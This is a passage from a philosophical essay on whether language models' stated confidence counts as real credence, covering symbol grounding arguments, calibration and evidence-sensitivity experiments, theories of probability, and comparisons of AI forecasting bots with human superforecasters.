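Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. It was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two were only moderately correlated. In Gemma, activity just before the answer predicted both measures, and each contained information that the other lacked. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are imperfect measures of a richer internal state. This fits Keeling and Street's warning about measurement, but it also strengthens the case that there is an internal state to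 measure.

These results go somewhat beyond what Keeling and Street concluded in 2024. Keeling and Street had evidence that models' internal states carry information about truth, but little evidence that those states come in degrees or guide decisions. Kumaran and colleagues found a graded state that predicts a choice, and some evidence that changing the state changes the choice. The state meets the condition of use better than the condition of accuracy. On these hard questions, Gemma's internal activity before answering separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of only 0.59, little better than guessing.

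The experiment tested only one kind of decision, on multiple-choice questions, in models that answered without reasoning first. The researchers changed the internal activity of only one model. A person's credence affects many decisions. If she becomes less sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, she should bet less on it, be readier to look it up and be less sure that the director of *Fight Club* also made *Seven*. Researchers could test whether changing a model's internal state for that one proposition has all these effects without changing its confidence about unrelated films.

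## Whether calibrated confidence requires grounded understanding

Suppose researchers did find a state inside a language model that tracked one proposition about *Fight Club* and affected every decision it should. A sceptic could still deny that this state was confidence that Fincher directed the film. The model has learned how people use the words "Fincher" and "film", but it has never met a director or watched anything. The sceptic might argue like this:

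1. To be confident to any degree that something is true, one has to grasp what would make it true.
2. Grasping that requires grounding, some connection between words and the things they are about.
3. A system trained only on text has no grounding.
4. So the numbers it produces are not degrees of confidence.

The argument combines claims by several writers. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states and then rejects a similar argument, that language models can't think because they have no senses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

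### Where the premises come from

The second premise goes back to a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that each unknown word leads only to other unknown words. He thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language and impossible for someone with no first language. Codebreakers do something similar, but they rely on a language they know and on their experience of the world.

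Harnad's solution is to connect some basic words to the senses. A child learns to recognise horses by sight, and "horse" becomes her name for them. She can then learn other words from descriptions. If she can also recognise stripes, she can learn what "zebra" means from the phrase "a horse with stripes".

Harnad criticised programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might learn to pick out the things that symbols refer to. Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text receives only words. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concludes that text is ungrounded, as Harnad concluded about symbols.

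In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue for the third premise with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the line and answers in one islander's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

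Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but their training data includes survival guides, while the octopus had seen only two people's chat. The chatbots' success therefore doesn't settle whether they know what a bear is. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only on text, and accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other information, such as photographs or the results of running a computer program.

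Quattrociocchi and colleagues make grounding the first of seven "fault lines" between human and machine judgement. For example, somebody who hears "say that again and see what happens" can recognise a threat from the speaker's voice and face, which are missing from a transcript. The other six concern how people interpret situations, draw on experience, pursue goals, reason about causes, monitor their own errors and care about the outcome.

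Some of their claims are too strong. Probes can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true, which counts against their description of a language model as wandering from word to word with no internal difference between true and false continuations. Their claim that models cannot withhold judgement is also too strong, because GPT-4o often abstained when it had the option, especially when its confidence was low. These findings don't affect the claim about grounding, because a model could monitor its errors even if its words weren't connected to anything.

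Kejriwal (2026), in *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, applies the idea of grounding directly to uncertainty, which the paper divides into four kinds.

| | Internal | Communicated |
|---|---|---|
| People | Degrees of belief | Hedges such as "probably" |
| Models | Average error over the training data ("risk") | Language optimised to suit people's preferences |

According to Kejriwal, people assign uncertainty through grounded, causal understanding, while language models assign it by minimising risk. Someone who reads "probably" in a chatbot's answer therefore takes the word to express a belief, although penalties in training produced it.

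Minimising risk is how a model learns, and causal understanding is a possible result of learning, so a system could in principle have both. Contrasting the two also overstates how much people rely on causal understanding. Someone who feels sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the name comes to mind easily isn't using causal understanding.

### Reliable numbers that may not be confidence

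A model's numbers could be reliable even if the sceptic is right that they are not confidence. To conclude that they are unreliable, the sceptic would also need the premise that only real confidence can be calibrated. That premise is false, because Foster and Vohra's forecaster becomes calibrated about the weather without having any beliefs about it.

Nakkiran and colleagues' results for base models also suggest that calibrated confidence does not require grounded understanding. These models have as weak a claim to grounding as any language model, but nearly all of them, even some very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can accept this result, since they say the gap between human and machine judgement persists even when a model's outputs are calibrated.

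Grounding doesn't guarantee calibration either. People have eyes, hands and a lifetime of experience, and they are still overconfident on most kinds of task.

### Meaning from other words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the second premise. They argue that a word's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other words and concepts. We could recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one bigger than a house for posting enormous parcels, without having seen either, because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. Some meaningful phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine", don't refer to anything.

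A model could learn such relations from text because people used their concepts when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They don't claim that models have everything people have. In their view, the ability to pick out a coconut is one part of what "coconut" means, and the octopus has other parts of its meaning.

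If they are right, a model's understanding of a claim should show in how its confidence in that claim affects its confidence in others. When its confidence that a letter has a stamp rises, its confidence that somebody paid to send the letter should rise too. Coherence, which is high in the best recent models, would then be evidence of understanding as well as of consistent arithmetic.

Coherence can't be enough, though. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that indefinitely many networks of concepts are consistent, and something has to determine which one fits our world. A model trained only on a long, consistent series of fantasy novels could have a rich network of concepts and coherent probabilities but be useless for predicting real elections. An ordinary model does better because much of its training text was written by people responding to the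 real world.

### Reference through other people

That connection may be enough for a model's words to refer to things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would not have said anything.

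Luke's only substantial belief about Peano describes Gödel, so his beliefs can't explain why the name refers to Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the name refers to him because Luke got it from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence gets the name from the same chain. Whether its words refer then depends on whether it belongs to our linguistic community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen are unconvinced by the obvious reasons for thinking it doesn't, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

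They also argue only that a model's *words* might refer, which is not enough to support the first premise. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke knows almost nothing about him, so reference doesn't require much understanding.

But another of their examples, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, casts doubt on the first premise. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean beeches when they say "beech", because they leave it to experts to say which trees those are. Suppose one of them reads that 80% of the trees in a park are beeches, and is therefore 80% confident that the tree by the gate is one. She has a degree of confidence about that tree even though she couldn't check by looking.

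If "grasping what would make a claim true" means being able to recognise when it is true, the first premise is false of people. If it only means knowing facts such as that beeches are trees and that botanists can identify them, the premise is plausible, but a model could learn such facts from text.

### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the third premise, at least for some models. They distinguish five things people call grounding: connecting words to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what speakers and listeners share in conversation, to a store of knowledge, or to the world itself. They argue that only the last, *referential grounding*, solves Harnad's problem, because the others connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them is about the world.

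They take their account of referential grounding from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. On these theories, a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so smoke without fire isn't a mistake. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual system for responding to edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

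Learning can also create functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback can therefore ground a language model. If raters reward answers partly for being true, a state that helps the model produce true answers can acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

Damani and colleagues rewarded a model more the better its stated confidence matched whether its answer was right. On this theory, its stated confidence would then have the function of tracking its accuracy. If the model gave 90% confidence to answers that were right half the time, it would be failing at something its training had selected it to do, as well as misleading its users.

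However, more grounding of this kind may not improve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that training on human preferences made one model's answer frequencies much less calibrated than when it only predicted text. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the same training made the model more grounded.

### Models that see and act

Many current chatbots also process images, so the third premise doesn't apply to them as stated. Bender and Koller expect that a model trained on photographs as well as text could learn some meaning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more skeptical, because such a model receives already processed image data instead of exploring its surroundings with a body.

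Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine a *sensorigraph*, an implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers fit millions of people with one at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would be closely connected to sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it would only have learned to continue records of other people's interactions with the world. It would have far more information about the world than a language model, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

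Unlike the sensorigraph network, models that act get feedback from the things they act on. When an agent runs a program it has written and gets an error message, that result depends on the program, not on what anybody has written about it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that human judgement is different because the world "pushes back" when people are wrong. An error message provides this kind of correction too, although they argue that adding tools to a language model makes it more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

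### Mathematics without the senses

Chalmers's objection to the second premise is more general. He asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. The idea resembles the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna's floating man, who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers's pure thinker judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

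We can imagine such a being without obvious contradiction, so Chalmers concludes that it is possible unless someone can show that thought depends on the senses. Some psychologists and philosophers have claimed that every concept, even *two*, consists partly of sensory representations. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for concepts like *red* but not for mathematical ones, and that it would apply only to human concepts anyway. Someone who accepts the second premise could still object that we are only imagining a machine that produces proofs and calling it a thinker.

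In 2026, AI systems provided real examples for this debate by solving mathematical problems that people had been unable to settle. Software checked some of the proofs step by step.

Much of mathematics is about things that nobody can perceive. Human mathematicians have no more sensory contact with a twenty-dimensional cube than a language model does. They may have built up the idea from ordinary shapes, and Chalmers agrees that this makes geometry a harder case than arithmetic. But it is hard to see what the sight of an ordinary cube would add to someone's confidence in a step of a proof about twenty dimensions, since whether the step is right depends on what follows from the definitions. A proof checker can show that a step is mistaken, much as trying a locked door shows someone that they were wrong to expect it to open.

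The proofs make it hard to maintain that reliable judgement about mathematics needs the senses, so the second premise is most plausible when limited to things people can perceive. That still covers many of the trivia questions in calibration tests. The proofs don't show that the systems understood what they proved, because the software that checks proofs only applies rules, and nobody thinks that it understands the proofs.

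### Four hard cases

A life table lists the chance that people of each age will die within a year. If it gives 2% for 70-year-olds and about 2% of them die within the year, the figure is calibrated, but the table isn't confident of anything. A sceptic could say that a language model is just an enormous table. One difference is that a person has to find the right row in a life table, whereas a language model has to identify what a question is about without that help.

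A connection to the world doesn't turn a reliable number into a degree of belief, as weather forecasting shows. Forecasters can run a model of the atmosphere 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and, if it rains in 35 of the runs, announce a 70% chance of rain. Researchers measure a language model's confidence in much the same way, by the agreement among its answers. The weather model has a closer connection to rain than any chatbot does, because weather stations and satellites supply its starting conditions, but few people would say that it believes anything about tomorrow.

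A person blind from birth may be 99% sure that ripe bananas are yellow and 60% sure that her neighbour's front door is green. She has learned about colours from what other people say, and she could be as well calibrated about them as anyone else. Text contains much of this information. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered important relations between colours, such as red being closer to orange than to green.

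Harnad's supporters have a good answer to this case. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that a learner can escape the circle of definitions if enough of the defining words are grounded in the senses, so not every word has to be. The blind person knows bananas and doors by touch, and can understand colour as a property of surfaces that other people detect by looking. A text-only model has no grounded words to start from. The example therefore shows that someone can have confidence about colours without seeing them, but not that she could have it without any senses.

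A layman repeating an expert may understand even less. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a treatment has an 80% chance of working, and she repeats the figure to her husband. She couldn't explain how the treatment works or how the doctor arrived at the number, and if the doctor had said 60%, she would have repeated that instead. Yet she may really be 80% confident, and use that figure to decide whether to book a holiday.

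| | Can be calibrated | Connected to the subject by senses or instruments | Has a degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life table | Yes | No | No |
| Weather model | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Blind person, on colours | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patient, on the treatment | Yes | No | Yes |

Unlike the table and the weather model, the two people use their numbers. The patient plans around hers, and she would change it if she learned that the doctor had mixed up two patients' files, but not if she learned that the doctor's car had a flat tyre. To see that only the mix-up affects the number, she needs some understanding of where the 80% came from, even if she needs no medical knowledge.

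### Unfamiliar questions

If grounding affects confidence estimates, the effect should be greatest where a system can't rely on familiar patterns. Suppose the octopus has overheard the islanders discuss 100 home-made devices, 30 of which worked. It could give the coconut catapult and every later invention a 30% chance of working, and stay calibrated as long as that success rate held.

An engineer who knows how rope and wood behave might give one invention an 80% chance of working and another 5%. A test for understanding should therefore measure how well confidence separates new cases, as well as calibration.

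Such a test would still not isolate the effect of the senses, because much of what the engineer knows is in textbooks. Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated on other tasks than on its training task. But people's confidence can also be uninformative on questions they know little about, as it was on Cash and colleagues' hard trivia, so a model's poor calibration on unfamiliar tasks isn't necessarily due to its lack of senses.

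### Irrelevant, conflicting and unreliable evidence

According to probability theory, evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, evidence against the claim should lower that confidence, and irrelevant information should leave it unchanged. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o follows this pattern, using questions about science, trivia and grade-school mathematics.

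The models answered each question and stated their confidence, either with no evidence or with one of several kinds of passage. The original passage supported the right answer. Other versions left out about half of it, replaced its sentences with false ones, or added some false sentences to it. An irrelevant passage came from a different question. For science and trivia, a "coincidental" version described someone reaching the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

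| Passage | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half removed | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Original plus false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer by luck | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False sentences only | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Good evidence raised both models' confidence on all three sets of questions, as it should. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure. A person who knows that animal cells get energy from their mitochondria should not become less sure of that after reading about a flat tyre.

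But the irrelevant passages also made the models' answers worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions fell from 67% to 53%, and its confidence fell by about the same amount, from 85% to 71%. In the paper's example of this case, the model wrongly answers "tire" and states a confidence of 0.1, which is appropriately low.

The results for false evidence are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The models rated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the evidence could change the answer. Suppose somebody is 90% sure of "mitochondria", reads a passage that says "chloroplasts", and switches to that answer with 80% confidence. Her confidence in "mitochondria" has fallen from 90% to at most 20%, but the experiment would record a drop of only 10 points. To test how evidence affects belief in one proposition, researchers have to ask about the same proposition before and after presenting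 the evidence.

One result looks like a failure to evaluate evidence. On the mathematics questions, false explanations raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, apparently because they looked like solutions, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 92% to 88% in the same situation, but it was right only 17% of the time.

The models' handling of lucky guesses shows that good judgement doesn't always produce good calibration. Kim and colleagues report that stated confidence didn't differ significantly between reliable and unreliable evidence, although average confidence was lower after the unreliable passage than after the original one for both models on all three sets of questions. On science and trivia, every lucky guess was right, so a model that sensibly distrusted the guesses would look underconfident. On trivia, GPT-4o stated 89.5% confidence after these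 passages and was right 99% of the time.

In a further test on science questions, all the evidence supported the right answer but its quality varied. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, and when it described a controlled experiment rather than a witness's observation. The patient would notice the same kind of difference between a specialist and a stranger. A model could also have learned it from how people write, since writers tend to sound surer when they cite a controlled experiment. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, found that models are less reliable in their choice of words. In controlled stories, models had only limited success at producing expressions of certainty or doubt that suited the situation.

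### Missing and conflicting symptoms

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, varied the evidence more systematically, using 45 invented descriptions of patients whose memory problems might come from Alzheimer's disease or depression. Some descriptions were clear, some left out useful information such as test results, and some contained symptoms of both conditions. Nazzal gave each description to GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, with three different prompts, and the model chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence.

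The model's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence. At a given strength of evidence, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 percentage points, but conflicting information lowered it by only 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Nazzal concludes that the model responded properly to missing information but not to conflict.

The average results for the 36 descriptions with a right answer suggest a more complicated picture.

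| | Clear | Conflicting | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 84% | 78% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 86% | 94% |

The model's confidence did fall when the symptoms conflicted, because conflicting symptoms partly cancel out and so favour one diagnosis less strongly overall. The 0.1-point figure is so small because Nazzal's analysis controls for this overall balance, and the model did not lower its confidence further for the conflict itself.

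That may be the right response. Suppose the two diagnoses start out equally likely, and each symptom independently doubles the odds of the diagnosis it supports. Two symptoms of Alzheimer's and none of depression give odds of 4 to 1 for Alzheimer's, or 80%. Four symptoms of Alzheimer's and two of depression give odds of 16 to 4, which is also 80%. An ideal reasoner would be equally confident in both cases. Conflicting symptoms should lower confidence below 80% only if they suggest something else, such as a careless examination or a patient who has both conditions.

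The model's errors do point to a problem with conflicting symptoms. It was least accurate in those cases, but it was less confident when information was missing. All the errors on conflicting cases came from one group, in which the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's but included signs of depression. The model was right in 4 of that group's 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. It seems to have given the signs of depression too much weight. The nine trials used only three descriptions, so a single misleading one could account for much of the result.

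The model's lower confidence when information was missing also has more than one explanation. Nazzal built the descriptions partly from "missing-information cues". If these stated, for example, that nobody had tested the patient's memory, the model could have become less confident because doctors usually hedge after writing such things, rather than because it understood that the evidence was incomplete. An experiment could separate these explanations by leaving out the same information without mentioning that it was missing.

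The clearest failure came on nine further descriptions in which the evidence was meant to favour neither of the two diagnoses, so confidence should have been close to 50%. The model's average confidence was 68%, even though its output in every trial also stated that more information was needed. The model could identify insufficient evidence without lowering its confidence enough.

Nazzal also ran the test on GPT-5.5, which made no errors on the cases with a right answer, but its average stated confidence was only 79%. Its confidence still varied with the strength and quality of the evidence. GPT-5.5 therefore diagnosed the patients more accurately than GPT-4.1-nano, but its stated confidence still poorly reflected how reliable its diagnoses were.

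None of this shows whether the senses would help. To find out, researchers could give the same descriptions to two otherwise identical models, one of which had also learned from images or from acting in the world. If grounding matters in the way the sceptic thinks, the model with this extra training should be better at telling which symptoms to trust when they conflict.

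## Whether confidence can be estimated or must be assigned by a person

GPT-5.5 made no errors in diagnosis, so its average confidence of 79% was too low if confidence should match how often answers are right. Philosophers have defended two other views of probability, and 79% may have been correct under one of them.

### Three views of a confidence number

On the first view, a confidence number is an estimate of how often similar answers turn out to be right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) connects calibration tests with frequentist statistics, which defines probability as the frequency of an outcome over many repetitions.

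On the second view, the number measures how far the evidence supports the claim. John Maynard Keynes held this view in 1921, Rudolf Carnap tried to make it mathematically exact in 1950, and Timothy Williamson defended a version in 2000 in which a person's evidence is everything she knows. Nazzal invented the patients and decided what was wrong with each one, so the diagnosis the symptoms favoured could be right every time. Among real patients with the same symptoms, perhaps one in five would have had something else. In that case, the symptoms supported about 79% confidence in the diagnoses, and GPT-5.5's confidence was correct.

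On the third view, the number is a stance that somebody takes. Bruno de Finetti, its best-known defender, wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that there is no true probability in the world for a person's number to match. He explained a person's probability by the price she would put on a bet. Suppose a friend names a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and you then choose whether she buys or sells the ticket at that price. If she thinks rain is 70% likely but names 60p, you can make her sell, and she expects to lose 10p. She expects the same loss if she names 80p and you make her buy. She can avoid an expected loss only by naming 70p.

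A machine can estimate a hit rate. GPT-4.1-mini did so after researchers trained it on its own record, and an insurer's spreadsheet also does so.

Measuring support is also open to machines, at least where there is a rule for it. Suppose *s* of an inventor's *n* earlier devices worked. In 1952 Carnap described a family of rules for the probability that the next one will work:

$$\frac{s+\lambda/2}{n+\lambda}$$

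The number *λ* sets how much evidence it takes to move the probability away from 50%. If 8 of 10 devices worked, the answer is 80% when *λ* is 0, 75% when it is 2 and 65% when it is 10. A computer can calculate these answers, but the results from the ten devices don't determine which *λ* to use. Keynes thought that evidence often doesn't support a numerical probability. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he argued, there may be no fact about whether rain is more likely than not.

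The second view therefore leaves a lot to judgement, but it doesn't require a person to make that judgement. Even if language models know nothing, and so have no evidence of their own on Williamson's version, a model could still work out how far a *doctor's* evidence supports a diagnosis.

Only the third view strongly supports the idea that confidence is assigned rather than estimated. If there is no correct number to find, the forecaster has to choose one. But de Finetti's account requires only that she name a price and accept bets at it. We need a further argument about commitment to conclude that a machine can't do this.

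### The argument from commitment

According to this argument, someone who assigns 80% confidence to a claim makes a commitment of that strength. She can do that only if she has something to lose and others can hold her to account. A language model meets neither condition, so it may calculate a number but can't assign one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close to this view when they describe human judgement as a commitment.

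The argument fits how people talk. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that speakers choose how strongly to word a claim partly by how much accountability they are willing to accept. Someone who says "I am sure the deadline is tomorrow" risks more criticism than someone who says "it might be tomorrow". Confident speakers are more persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. People who hedge keep the trust of others for longer.

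The same research gives a reason to want estimates from someone with less at stake. People hedge more when they talk to a manager or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious. Listeners try to allow for this. In one experiment, they took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two were equally common. Accountability gives speakers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to say something other than what they believe.

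The argument also does not account well for private confidence. Suppose a woman writes in her diary that she is 70% sure her neighbours will move out this year, and never shows the entry to anyone. She loses nothing if she is wrong, and nobody will ask her to explain herself. Yet she clearly has her own degree of confidence.

A defender could reply that the diarist is still committed in a weaker sense, because she would bet on the neighbours moving at the right odds, plan around it, and be mildly surprised if they stayed. But a machine that acts on its estimates can be committed in something like that sense too. So if commitment means being ready to act, some machines may be able to assign confidence, but if it means being answerable to others, the diarist hasn't assigned any.

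### Scores, institutions and other people's money

Forecasting tournaments show whether forecasters need something at stake to give good probabilities. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and give a probability. In spring 2026, outside developers competed for $50,000. If a bot did well, its developer received the prize.

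Metaculus also entered bots of its own, which could not win money. One of them came first in early 2025 and another came second in the following tournament, though none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Developers with a prize to win may build better bots, but a bot does not need a stake in the result to forecast well. (The standard prompt for Metaculus's bots does supply an imaginary one, by telling the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job.)

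An institution can be accountable for a probability that its own staff don't believe. For example, a weather service can announce a 70% chance of rain based on a computer model, even if the forecaster on duty thinks the chance is 60%. The public can still complain to the service, and the service can correct its methods.

A group can even issue a probability that none of its members holds. Metaculus combines its ten human professionals' forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, which is the average of the two middle forecasts. If those are 62% and 68%, the team's forecast is 65%, though perhaps none of the ten would have chosen it. A company could similarly accept responsibility for the probabilities its chatbot calculates.

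Programs that trade on their own forecasts come closest to taking a stance as de Finetti understood it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a start-up founder who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders whose programs lost money would have had less reason to mention their results.

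Such a program is ready to buy or sell at particular prices, so it meets de Finetti's requirement whether or not it makes money. It bets with its owner's money, but a human trader at a bank also bets with other people's money. The trader can lose her job and feel ashamed, and nothing here shows that a loss matters to a program in a similar way. The premise that commitment needs a personal stake would therefore still exclude the program, but it would not explain why the program's prices are worse than the trader's.

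### Events that happen only once

One-off events are the best test of whether a person has to assign a confidence number. When Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026, nobody could look up the answer, and the same situation will never recur. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a model's training data can't include the outcomes of future events.

Such events are a problem for the hit-rate view because we need to decide which cases count as similar. Suppose that in any ten weeks, 1% of large private companies file for a flotation, as do 5% of AI companies and 20% of companies whose directors have publicly discussed one. A company could belong to all three groups, so its chance of filing could be 1%, 5% or 20%. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest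 group with reliable statistics. But there may be no statistics on AI companies whose directors have discussed a flotation, and the narrowest group contains only OpenAI.

The other two views don't avoid the problem completely. Somebody who measures support must still decide which past cases are relevant evidence and how relevant they are. De Finetti left that decision to each person, who still has to make it. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major view of probability faces some version of the problem.

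Machines can choose reference classes too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research up to May 2026, reports a survey of people who had built bots for an autumn 2025 tournament. Among makers of the 15 highest-placed winning bots, 40% said their bots explicitly calculated how often similar events had happened, compared with 7% in the bottom half. About a third of all winners, and no non-winners, had their bots look up similar questions that had already been settled. The survey was small, and better developers may simply have used more techniques of every kind.

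No single event can show which reference class was right. If OpenAI doesn't file, that is compatible with forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20%. But over hundreds of different questions, a forecaster who tends to choose informative classes will get better scores than one who doesn't, so we can test a forecaster's skill at choosing them.

### Bots against crowds and experts

Early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters mostly came from tests on questions whose answers were already known, where the models were supposed to forecast as though it were an earlier date. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these tests as unreliable, because later information can leak into a model's training data or search results, and models are bad at ignoring it. The following comparisons use questions that were still open when the forecasters answered.

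The best-known benchmark is ForecastBench, which compares models with ordinary people and with superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

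By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the autumn scores on an index of 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty.

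| Forecaster | ForecastBench index |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |
| Saying 50% every time | 50 |

Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Even the best forecasters, human or machine, are therefore far from being able to foresee events.

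The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but accepts that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts.

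Metaculus avoids this weakness by giving its Pros and the bots the same questions in the same season, and it hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It compares the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of a team of the best bots, usually ten of them. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
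|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The spring gap was also within the range of chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions.

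The Pros' lead is clearer when they are compared individually. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining bots helps only if the bots are good, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and programs. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the standings on 20 August, when a bot was first and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

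On short-term questions with clear answers, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Pros have a personal stake in their forecasts because they have professional reputations to protect. The bots have no such stake, yet the difference in accuracy between the two teams is now too small to detect.

### Whose judgement the scores measure

A bot could do well by copying people who have something at stake. When a ticket that pays £1 trades at 36p, traders have backed a 36% probability with their own money. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and many contestants were given the current price or crowd forecast before answering. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

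In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score on these questions by just repeating the price.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| The benchmark's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

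The test models did little better than predicting 50% every time when they weren't given the market price. When they were given it, they would have done even better by repeating it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the likelihood that a few of so many entries would beat the market by luck.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat it on a test that makes no such allowance. Dominus thinks this test is fair for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is a good defence of the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start, but a weaker one of Cassi's system, which people singled out because it was already near the top of the table.

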